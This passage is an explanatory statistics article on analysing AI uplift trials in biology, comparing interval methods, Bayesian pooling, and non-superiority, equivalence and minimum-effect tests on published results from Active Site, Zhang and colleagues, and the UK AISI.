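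To give the probability that a particular range contains the true effect, a statistician also needs to state how plausible different effects were before the trial. A virologist who expected a large uplift and a sceptic who expected none could accept the same confidence interval and still disagree about the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.

If a large trial is repeated at the same size, the second estimate will fall inside the first trial's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time on average, because chance affects both estimates. The width of the interval reflects only chance, so it would not increase if half the control arm had secretly used a chatbot.

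### Why methods disagree when successes are rare

The logarithmic method is common because anyone can do it on a calculator. It takes the logarithm of the risk ratio and gives it this standard error:

√(1/4 + 1/5 − 1/77 − 1/76) = 0.65

Going 1.96 of these either side of the logarithm of 0.79, and converting back, gives the interval from 0.22 to 2.83.

Almost all of the standard error comes from the first two fractions, which divide by the numbers of successes. If the same nine successes had come from 1,500 people, the standard error would have been 0.67, no better than with 153. A ratio becomes more precise when more people succeed, so adding participants helps only if some of them succeed.

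The upper limit of 2.83 differs from Koopman's 2.62 because the two methods estimate chance variation differently. The logarithmic method estimates it once, from the observed four and five successes, and uses that estimate for every hypothetical ratio. Koopman's method recalculates it for each ratio. If the true ratio were 2.62, the expected counts would be about 6.4 successes in the AI arm and 2.4 in the control arm, and Koopman's method measures how surprising four and five would be in that case. The logarithmic method also assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is a poor description when one more or one fewer success changes the ratio so much.

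The logarithmic and Koopman intervals nearly agree when both arms have many successes. On the cell culture task, 53 people in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm succeeded. The logarithmic interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.97 to 1.60, and Koopman's is 0.97 to 1.62.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend Koopman's method for ratios in samples of any size, and advise against the logarithmic method unless each arm has at least 75 people. Active Site's arms just pass that threshold, but the two methods' upper limits still differ by 0.2, so the number of successes is a better guide than the number of people to whether the logarithmic method is suitable. Hong and colleagues call their Koopman interval "exact", but Fagerland and colleagues class the method as an approximation whose coverage can fall below 95%, particularly when success is rare and the arms are unequal in size. Fagerland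 and colleagues suggest a truly exact method by Agresti and Min for researchers who need guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, though it usually gives a wider interval.

The choice of interval method can decide whether a trial seems to show an effect. Fagerland and colleagues cite a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest. Seven of 34 children on the standard dose survived for 24 hours, against one of 34 on a high dose, so the ratio of survival rates is 7. The logarithmic interval for that ratio runs from 0.91 to 54, which includes 1, the value for no difference. Koopman's interval runs from 1.21 to 43 and excludes it. A developer who saw both intervals before choosing one could choose whichever gave the preferred conclusion, so researchers should name the method before they collect data.

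### When nobody in the control arm succeeds

If four people in the AI arm had completed the core sequence and nobody in the control arm had, the risk ratio would be undefined. The logarithmic method would also fail, because its standard error includes one divided by the number of successes in the control arm.

A common fix is to add half a success to each arm. In this example, that turns an undefined ratio into an estimate of 8.9, with an interval from 0.5 to 162, but these numbers depend heavily on the added half, which was never observed. Koopman's method needs no such addition, and would give a lower limit of about 1.06 and an upper limit of infinity. The infinite upper limit is reasonable because data like these cannot rule out a control rate so small that the ratio is enormous.

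The ratio's lower limit is just above 1, which suggests a real effect. But Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +12.6 points, which includes zero, and the one-sided Fisher's exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives a p-value of 0.06. With counts this small, the approximations behind the intervals are too rough to settle a borderline case. It is sensible to report the difference first, along with the control arm's own interval (0% to 4.8% here). The ratio then needs a note that its lower limit is close to 1 and that the data give no upper limit.

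If nobody in either arm succeeded, as nearly happened on the harder attack chains in the UK cyber trial, the ratio of success rates would be uninformative, but the difference would still have a useful interval. For arms of Active Site's size, Newcombe's method gives −4.8 to +4.8 percentage points. The Wald interval would run from zero to zero, which would look like proof that AI access has no effect.

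### Cell culture and the intermediate steps

Far more people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole core sequence. In this table, the published percentages determine the counts, and the intervals are those of Hong and colleagues:

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 of 76 | 63 of 77 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
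| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of uplift. The one-sided p-value is 0.059, and it drops to 0.025 among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues did not correct the individual tasks for multiple testing, since each measures a separate skill, so one low p-value among several is weaker evidence than it would be alone. The interval for the uplift is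 still informative, as it includes both a small loss and a gain of 28 points.

Which result is more precise depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The interval for the difference is 30 percentage points wide for cell culture and 17 for the core sequence. For the ratio, cell culture has the narrower interval, with an upper limit 1.7 times the lower limit, compared with 11 times for the core sequence. When hardly anyone succeeds, the ratio of success rates can vary widely even though the difference between them stays small.

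The AI arm did slightly worse at cloning, where the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Its lead in virus production may partly reflect its lead in cell culture, because participants could attempt virus production only after successfully maintaining cells.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site reports 16 of 17, apparently counting only the steps of the three core tasks. Either figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes the last step of a task has also completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people in one arm can put that arm ahead on several steps.

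A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. Hong and colleagues fitted a model that estimates, for each task, the odds that someone with AI access gets further than someone without it. The probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The model assumes that access multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. This assumption is doubtful for cloning, where the AI arm led until the end and then fell behind. Hong and colleagues also argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but an eight-week trial cannot confirm it.

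### Pooling the five tasks

The interval for each task is wide, but the tasks together contain 765 results, five for each participant. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined these in a Bayesian model. The model starts from a prior, which is a description of how plausible different effects are before the data, and updates it with the results to give a probability for each possible effect. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of that probability, so it is correct to say that the effect has a 95% chance of lying inside it, if one accepts the model and its prior.

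Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating a separate effect for each task and assuming the same effect for all five. Separate estimates would ignore what success at one task suggests about the others, and assuming a single effect would ignore that the AI models' advice was clearly better for cell culture than for cloning. The statistical model treats the five effects as related but not identical, as if drawn from a larger population of effects, and estimates that population's average and spread from the data. It then pulls each task's estimate towards the average. Estimates for tasks with few successes move furthest because their data are least reliable. If the effects clearly differ between tasks, the model estimates a larger spread and pulls the estimates less.

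The model also gives each participant a level of skill that carries over from task to task, because successes were concentrated among the same people. Nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, multiplying the three success rates would give only two or three. The successes overlapped partly because virus production depended on cell culture. A model that ignored this overlap would treat five results from one person as if they came from five people.

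Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Including individual skill improved the score from −362.7 to −309.0, while partial pooling improved it by less than 2 points over separate effects for each task. This is strong evidence for including skill but gives little reason to prefer partial pooling. Hong and colleagues report that all four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

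The paper therefore contains three risk ratios that are easy to confuse:

| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval | Type of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the nine successes | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Confidence |
| Core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Credible |
| A new "typical" task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Credible |

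The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence. The estimate for the core sequence rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, and the model gives those results more weight than a shortfall of one person on the primary endpoint. This is a reasonable way to use the data, but Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had finished. They could not have adapted the preregistered comparison to the results.

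Summaries of the trial have already blurred these distinctions. Active Site tells general readers that its confidence intervals are wide and that its best estimate of uplift is between 0.69 and 2.4. Those limits come from the pooled model's credible interval for the core sequence, which is much narrower than the confidence interval. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". That figure refers to completing a whole task, and the analysis of steps used a different model.

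The figure of 1.42 also depends on what "typical" means. Hong and colleagues obtained it by using their statistical model to predict results for new people on a new reverse-genetics task, and the same predictions gave an 85.5% probability that AI access helps. This assumes that the five tasks represent the wider range of such work, although the researchers chose them deliberately and included a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids. Five tasks are also too few to show precisely how much the effect varies between tasks, so the prior has some influence on the width of the interval.

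A typical ratio also doesn't show how difficult the task is. The model measures the effect of AI access as an odds ratio, and the same odds ratio produces different risk ratios depending on the success rate without AI. An odds ratio of 1.6 would raise a 78% success rate to 85%, a risk ratio of 1.09, but would raise a 7% success rate to about 11%, a risk ratio of 1.5.

The ratio of 1.42 also does not apply to a project that requires several tasks. If three tasks each had a ratio of 1.42, and success at one were unrelated to success at the others, the ratio for completing all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks in this trial was 1.32, because the effects differed between tasks and the same people tended to succeed at all of them.

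## Tests that rule out an effect of concern

A confidence interval contains the uplifts that a trial has not excluded. A developer who wants to claim that a model's uplift is too small to matter also has to name an uplift that would matter and show that the data exclude it. The tests for this come from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*).

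Before these tests were common, drug researchers used a workaround that Schuirmann (1987) called the "power approach" and examined in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. In trials comparing how much of a drug two formulations deliver to the body, researchers tested for any difference at the 0.05 level. If they found none, they supported the claim of equivalence by showing that the trial had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered.

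This approach penalises precise trials. In the invented trial with 1,000 people per arm, the 5-point uplift was significant, so a researcher using the power approach could not call it small, even if only uplifts above 10 points mattered. The approach also ignores the size and direction of a non-significant estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 on the core sequence. Because that is below 80%, the power approach cannot rule out an effect of that size. Yet the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm, which is evidence against an odds ratio of 3. A direct test of that value by the logarithmic method gives a one-sided p-value of 0.025.

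### The non-superiority test

The direct test reverses the null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, and asks whether the data contradict this. Write Δ for the true risk difference, d for the observed one and M for the margin. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: Δ ≥ M
- Alternative hypothesis: Δ < M

The test statistic measures how many standard errors (SE) the observed difference lies from the margin:

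z = (d − M) / SE

A result far below the margin gives a large negative z. If the true uplift equalled the margin, z would be −1.645 or lower in 5% of trials, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when z is −1.645 or lower. The null hypothesis also covers every larger uplift, but the calculation can use the margin alone because a low result that would be surprising if the true uplift were 10 points would be even more surprising if it were 20.

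In the invented trial with 100 people per arm, the observed uplift was 5 points and the standard error was 4.7 points. For a margin of 10 points, z is −1.07 and the one-sided p-value is 0.14, so the trial has not ruled out an uplift of 10 points. With 1,000 people per arm and the same success rates, the standard error is 1.5 points, z is −3.4 and the p-value is 0.0003, so the larger trial does rule out an uplift of 10 points.

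A small trial now works against the developer, because it tends to fail to reject the null hypothesis that the uplift is worrying. A false positive now means declaring a worrying uplift too small to matter, so the 5% limit applies to that error.

Medical statisticians usually call this a non-inferiority test, because they describe it from the side of the group with fewer resources. Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)*, give the example of a weight-loss trial in which one plan gives everyone an app and a coach, while a cheaper plan starts everyone on the app and adds coaching only for people who lose too little weight. The cheaper plan is non-inferior if the data show that the coached plan's average advantage is less than 5.62 pounds. In an uplift trial, the AI arm has the extra resource,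 and the test checks whether its advantage is smaller than the margin. Ghosh and colleagues use "non-superiority" for the test at the other end of the range.

### Adding a lower test

An equivalence test also sets a lower margin, and asks whether the effect lies between the two. The best-known version is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". The upper test is the non-superiority test. The lower test, for a lower margin of −L, has the null hypothesis Δ ≤ −L and the statistic

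z = (d + L) / SE

and it rejects when z is 1.645 or higher. Researchers may claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

Running both tests at 5% keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, rather than raising it to 10%. The true effect cannot be both above the upper margin and below the lower one, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true. Ghosh and colleagues give this reason and confirm the error rate with simulations.

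Lakens applies TOST to a replication of a psychology study, which had reported that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. In the replication, the 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale and the 89 in the organic-food group averaged 5.22. With margins of 0.384 points in each direction, the two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. Both are below 0.05, so the replication ruled out an effect larger than 0.384 points in either direction. By convention, researchers report only the larger p-value, because if that test rejects, the other does too. Lakens says the upper test alone would have been enough here, since the replicators mainly wanted to know whether the effect was smaller than the upper margin.

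Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests such as TOST whenever an uplift trial gives a non-significant result, with margins that are relevant to policy and fixed in advance. For most safety decisions, though, the upper of TOST's two one-sided tests is normally enough, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that it does not help attackers too much, and a model that slightly hinders them poses no extra danger.

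The lower test matters when a large negative effect would cast doubt on the trial. Suppose the AI arm finished 20 points behind the control arm because the model kept refusing requests and participants wasted days trying to get around the refusals. The trial would easily pass the upper test, but attackers who could get around them might do much better than the participants. The lower test also matters if the claim is two-sided, for example that a new model changes people's performance no more than the model it replaces.

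TOST needs a fairly precise trial, because it can't show equivalence if the confidence interval it uses is wider than the gap between the margins. For Active Site's cell culture task, where more than half of the participants succeeded, TOST would not have shown equivalence within ±10 percentage points even if both arms had identical success rates.

### Why a 5% test uses a 90% interval

The rule for the upper test can be rearranged. Saying that (d − M) / SE is at most −1.645 is the same as saying that

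d + 1.645 × SE ≤ M

The left-hand side is the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval. This interval misses the true value in 10% of trials, about 5% at each end. A one-sided test uses only one end, so its 5% error rate matches a 90% interval, not a 95% one. The non-superiority test therefore passes when the upper limit of the 90% interval is below the margin, and TOST passes when the whole interval lies between the two margins.

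Drug regulators accept 90% intervals when a company wants to show that a generic drug is equivalent to the original. For non-inferiority trials, they often require a one-sided test at 2.5%, which corresponds to the upper limit of a 95% interval. They do this because a company that claims its drug is better usually has to pass a two-sided test at 5%, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. A one-sided test at 5% would hold non-inferiority claims to a lower standard.

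A claim that a model is safe is easier to defend at the stricter level, although the test then requires more participants. The stricter level halves the chance of clearing a model whose uplift equals the margin, from one in 20 to one in 40, and readers can check the claim against the 95% interval that most papers already report.

Ruling out the margin and finding a significant uplift are separate questions, and a trial can do both, neither, or only one, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out. These invented trials use the simple interval formula and a margin of 10 points:

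| People per arm | Successes, control and AI | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Rules out 10 points at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 and 15 | −2.7 to 12.7 | −4.1 to 14.1 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 100 and 105 | −1.7 to 2.7 | −2.2 to 3.2 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 and 150 | 2.6 to 7.4 | 2.1 to 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 10 and 30 | 11.0 to 29.0 | 9.3 to 30.7 | Yes | No |

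A paper would report both of the top two rows as "no significant difference", but only the second supports a claim that the uplift is below 10 points. Lakens calls a result like the first "undetermined". The third row shows that the model helps, but by less than the margin.

### The test on Active Site's results

Active Site designed its laboratory trial to test whether AI access helps. Hong and colleagues call it a superiority trial, and they registered no margin. The margins below are illustrative and were not fixed before the results came out, so the outcomes show how the test behaves but are weaker evidence about safety than a planned test would give.

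On the core sequence, the observed difference was −1.4 points, with a standard error of 3.8. For a margin of 5 points, z is (−1.4 − 5) / 3.8, or −1.68. This is just below −1.645, so the simple test rules out an uplift of 5 points, with a p-value of 0.047.

That conclusion is fragile, because it relies on the Wald interval. Newcombe's 90% interval runs from −8.3 to +5.4 points. It includes 5, so the better method does not rule out a 5-point uplift. This table repeats the exercise for margins of 5, 10 and 15 points and for risk ratios of 2, 2.8 and 5:

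| Scale and method | 90% upper limit | Margins that a 5% test rules out | 95% upper limit | Margins that a 2.5% test rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, Newcombe | +5.4 points | 10 and 15 | +6.9 points | 10 and 15 |
| Difference, Wald | +4.9 points | 5, 10 and 15 | +6.1 points | 10 and 15 |
| Ratio, Koopman | 2.20 | 2.8 and 5 | 2.62 | 2.8 and 5 |
| Ratio, logarithmic | 2.30 | 2.8 and 5 | 2.83 | 5 |

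All the methods rule out differences of 10 and 15 points and a ratio of 5 in this trial, and none rules out a ratio of 2. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold ratio as their example of a worrying effect, and the median forecaster expected an uplift of 15 points. The data also exclude a 10-point difference among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, for whom the 95% upper limit is 8.2 points.

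The other results depend on the interval method and the significance level, which have nothing to do with the AI models. At the 5% level, a margin of 5 points passes with the Wald interval but fails with Newcombe's. A ratio of 2.8 passes at the 5% level with the logarithmic method. At the 2.5% level, it fails with that method but passes with Koopman's.

Whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio can also change the conclusion. Doubling the control arm's 6.6% success rate would add 6.6 points. Newcombe's 90% upper limit of 5.4 points for the difference rules out an uplift that large, but Koopman's upper limit of 2.20 for the ratio does not rule out a doubling. Both results can hold because the true control rate may be lower than 6.6%. A rise from 3.9% to 7.8%, for example, would be a doubling but would add only 3.9 points. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the trial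 ruled out a 10-point uplift, even though a critic could correctly reply that it did not rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues make one such claim, that their results for a "typical" task likely rule out effects greater than 2.62-fold. That limit comes from the pooled model's credible interval, not from a test with a known error rate over repeated trials.

### Ruling out an effect on several tasks

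The core sequence is a single endpoint, but a developer might want to make the broader claim that uplift is below the margin on every task in a trial. To support that claim, the developer has to pass a non-superiority test on each task. Because all of the tests must pass, each can use the full 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

Requiring the test on every task to pass keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5%, even though running more tests usually raises the chance of error. Suppose that AI access raises success at cell culture by 20 points and has no effect on the other four tasks. The claim that uplift is below 15 points on every task is then false. The developer could make it only if the cell culture test passed by mistake, which happens in at most 5% of trials. Requiring the other four tests to pass as well can only make a false claim less likely. Statisticians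 call this the intersection-union principle. TOST applies it to two null hypotheses, both of which must be rejected, and *Sample size determination for proving equivalence* (1999) uses it to derive a version of TOST for ratios of averages.

The principle does not cover a claim that uplift is small on at least one task. A developer making that claim about five tasks would have five chances to pass by luck, and would need to correct for multiple comparisons.

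Newcombe's 90% upper limits for Active Site's tasks are:

| Task | 90% upper limit for the difference | Below 10 points? | Below 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | +14.8 points | No | Yes |
| Cell culture | +25.9 points | No | No |
| Molecular cloning | +7.2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Virus production | +15.9 points | No | No |
| RNA measurement | +11.7 points | No | Yes |

The trial does not support a claim that uplift is below 15 points on every task, because cell culture and virus production both fail the test at that margin. All tasks pass only if the margin is raised to about 26 points. The core sequence includes both of those tasks but passes with a margin of 10, because so few people completed it. A claim that the trial ruled out a 10-point uplift should therefore specify that it applies to finishing the whole sequence.

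Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If each of five tests had an 80% chance of passing and the results were independent, all five would pass only 33% of the time. In practice, the same people tend to succeed at several tasks, so the results are correlated and the chance that all five pass is usually higher.

Correcting for multiple comparisons in these tests would make it harder to conclude that the uplift is small, whereas the correction in OpenAI's study made it harder to conclude that there was any uplift. A developer who corrected anyway would be requiring more evidence of safety than the 5% level does.

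### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always pass the test by setting it just above the upper limit of the confidence interval. The margin could be 6 points if the upper limit is 5.4, or 41 points if it is 40.

Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, and everyone would have agreed before the trial that 10 points was worrying. A trial of Active Site's size might end with an upper limit near 30. If the developer then announced that only uplifts above 35 points were a concern, the trial would pass the test. The developer can choose a threshold above the upper limit whatever the result, so the chance of wrongly declaring a worrying uplift too small to matter is 100% rather than 5%.

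Limited freedom to change the margin after seeing the results does less harm than full freedom, but it still makes a misleading pass more likely. Suppose the smallest uplift worth worrying about is 10 points, the true uplift is 12, and 6.6% of the control arm succeed. A trial of this size would wrongly rule out an uplift of 10 points or more roughly 3% of the time. If the developer could switch to a margin of 15 whenever the test at 10 failed, the chance of announcing a pass would rise to about 15%. The claim that uplift is below 15 points would be true, but it would be wrong to present it as evidence that the uplift is too small to worry about.

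For the same reason, researchers can legitimately test several margins on one trial and report them all, as in the tables above. With one method and one confidence level, all of those tests use the same upper limit. A test can wrongly rule out an effect only if that limit falls below the true uplift, which happens in about 5% of trials however many margins the researchers try. Researchers cannot tell from the data which of those margins matters.

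The choice of method needs the same protection. Researchers who plan to make a safety claim should register the endpoint, scale, margin, significance level and interval method before they collect data. If the claim covers several tasks, they should register the list of tasks too. Dropping cell culture and virus production after seeing the results would have left three Active Site tasks, all of which pass with a margin of 15 points.

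## Tests that establish an effect of concern

A trial can fail to rule out a worrying uplift without showing that one exists. The invented trial with 100 people per arm could not exclude an uplift of 10 points, but this does not prove that the model adds 10 points. A claim that a model gives dangerous help needs a separate test, which puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

### The minimum-effect test

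Rejecting an uplift of zero is not enough to support that claim, because zero was also rejected in the invented trial with 1,000 people per arm, where the uplift was below 10 points.

In 1999, the psychologists Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors proposed a stricter alternative, the minimum-effect test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is negligible, rather than exactly zero. They measured effects by how much of the variation in people's results a treatment explains, and gave 1% or less as one example of a negligible share. That scale works poorly for rare, dangerous successes. AI access that raised a success rate from 0.5% to 2.5% would explain only about 0.7% of the variation, although the rate would be five times as high. Uplift researchers can instead set the boundary for a negligible effect in percentage points or as a ratio.

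In the same notation as the non-superiority test, the hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: Δ ≤ M
- Alternative hypothesis: Δ > M

The test also uses the same statistic, z = (d − M) / SE, but rejects when z is 1.645 or higher. That happens when the lower limit of the 90% confidence interval (the 95% interval for a test at the 2.5% level) is at or above the margin.

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed in the control arm and 30 of 100 in the AI arm. The uplift is 20 points, with a standard error of 5.5. Testing against a margin of 10 points gives a z of 1.83 and a p-value of 0.03. The trial establishes an uplift above 10 points at the 5% level. It narrowly fails to do so at the 2.5% level, because the 95% interval starts at 9.3 points.

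If only 22 people in the AI arm succeed, the observed uplift is 12 points, which is above the 10-point margin and significantly different from zero (p = 0.02). But the minimum-effect test gives a p-value of 0.35, because if the true uplift were exactly 10 points, about a third of trials this size would show 12 points or more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the true uplift exceeds the margin, though most readers would conclude that it does if a critic of the developer truthfully reported "a significant uplift of 12 points".

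Because this test is designed to avoid calling a harmless model dangerous, it misses many dangerous ones. If AI access raised the success rate from 10% to 25%, a trial with 100 people per arm would establish an uplift above 10 percentage points only about a quarter of the time. If a missed effect is the worse error in this field, as Vaccaro and colleagues hold, safeguards should not depend on a positive result from this test.

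### Reading the result from the interval

The non-superiority test and the minimum-effect test use opposite ends of the same interval, so readers can classify a trial by where its interval lies. These invented trials have a margin of 10 points:

| Position of the 90% interval | People per arm | Successes, control and AI | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the margin, includes zero | 1,000 | 100 and 105 | −1.7 to 2.7 | Worrying uplift ruled out |
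| Below the margin, above zero | 1,000 | 100 and 150 | 2.6 to 7.4 | The model helps, but by less than the margin |
| Across the margin, includes zero | 100 | 10 and 15 | −2.7 to 12.7 | Undecided |
| Across the margin, above zero | 100 | 10 and 22 | 3.6 to 20.4 | The model helps, but perhaps not enough to matter |
| Above the margin | 100 | 10 and 30 | 11.0 to 29.0 | Worrying uplift established |

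Three of these trials would be significant under an ordinary significance test, although they support three different conclusions about safety. As with TOST, researchers can run both margin tests on one trial without correcting for multiple testing.

### A study with a large uplift

Few public uplift studies have found an effect big enough to make the minimum-effect test worth running. The clearest case is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer. The AI arm could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The control arm had the internet but no AI tools.

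The problems came from eight task sets related to biosecurity. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered 206 questions from six of the sets, usually two people per question. They switched arms between questions. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on the two sets of longer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to a single arm. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for most of the short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

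Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets, and about 90% of its participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The exception was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, where the AI arm averaged 0.534 and the control arm 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. This is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, and the instructions left out a section that the scoring guide covered.

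Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Unequal time limits weaken this comparison, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90 on sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

A bigger limitation is that ten people produced the results on six of the eight sets. Each worked in both arms, so differences in ability largely cancel out. With 206 questions, the results show fairly well how AI access affected these ten people, but much less well how it would affect other novices.

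### From odds ratio to risk ratio

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way in their results section, but in their abstract they write only "more accurate", which most people will read as a ratio of success rates. A ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to 21%, but they report about 17%.

To convert the number, start with the control arm's odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219 in the AI arm, and dividing 0.219 by 1.219 turns them back into an accuracy of 18%. The risk ratio is therefore 18% over 5%, or 3.6. In one step, with p for the control arm's success rate:

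risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

The same formula converts the limits of the interval to 2.4 and 5.3. It treats the control arm's 5% as exact, which it isn't, and the answer depends on that rate:

| Control arm's accuracy | AI arm's accuracy | Risk ratio for an odds ratio of 4.16 | Converted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 2.6 to 6.5 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
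| 10% | 32% | 3.2 | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |

At a baseline of 5%, the converted interval can be set against risk ratios of 2, 2.8 and 5. Anthropic has used 2.8 and 5 in judging written plans. The p-values below are approximate, because they come from the published interval and not from the raw data:

| Margin (risk ratio) | Same margin as an odds ratio | p-value, uplift above margin | p-value, uplift below margin | Conclusion at the 2.5% level |
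|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | Exceeded |
| 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Undecided |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Undecided |

The study establishes that AI access more than doubled accuracy on these questions. The estimated ratio is 3.6, but the data do not establish that the true ratio is above 2.8. At the 2.5% level, they neither establish nor rule out a fivefold increase. A 5% test for an uplift below fivefold falls almost exactly on the significance threshold. If the control arm's true accuracy were above about 6.4%, the data would rule out a fivefold increase at the 2.5% level too.

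Someone who misread 4.16 as a risk ratio would happen to reach the same three conclusions. With a margin of 2.5, however, they would wrongly conclude that the effect exceeds the margin, because the unconverted lower limit is 2.63 and the converted limit is 2.4.

The ranking of individual task sets can also depend on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, average scores were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they were 10.4% and 41.3%. The pathogen test has the larger difference, 31 percentage points against 23, but the virology test has the larger risk ratio, 5.4 against 4.0. Zhang and colleagues describe the fourfold rise on the pathogen test as the most extreme case, but it is the more extreme of these two only when uplift is measured as a difference.

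### AISI's study of virology protocols

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar odds ratio on a different written task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, but the report does not include the confidence level. AISI scores such protocols from 1 to 10 and treats those below 5 as infeasible because they lack an essential component.

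AISI doesn't give the internet group's success rate, so readers can't confidently convert the odds ratio to a risk ratio. If 5% of that group wrote a feasible protocol, the risk ratio would be 4.0, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.9, and the study would establish more than a doubling. If half did, the ratio would be 1.6, with an interval from 1.5 to 1.8, and the same published figures would rule out a doubling. The lower limit stays above 2 only if the internet group's success rate was below about 22%.

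*AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, Transformer's news story about the report, treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. It says AI makes it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol, which is close to correct only if success without AI was very rare. The story adds that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory, but the odds ratio is for writing protocols, and AISI used the laboratory to check whether selected protocols worked, as a way of validating its scores.

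AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no success rates or control group for this claim, so the effect can't be tested against a margin. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence of uplift, because determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no later study of novices in biology.

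### Why laboratory results can differ

By contrast, the Active Site laboratory trial gave a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio on the core sequence, which rules out ratios of 2.8 and 5 but not 2. Zhang and colleagues' converted interval starts at 2.4, so the two intervals barely overlap. A rough test of whether the two ratios are equal gives a p-value of about 0.03.

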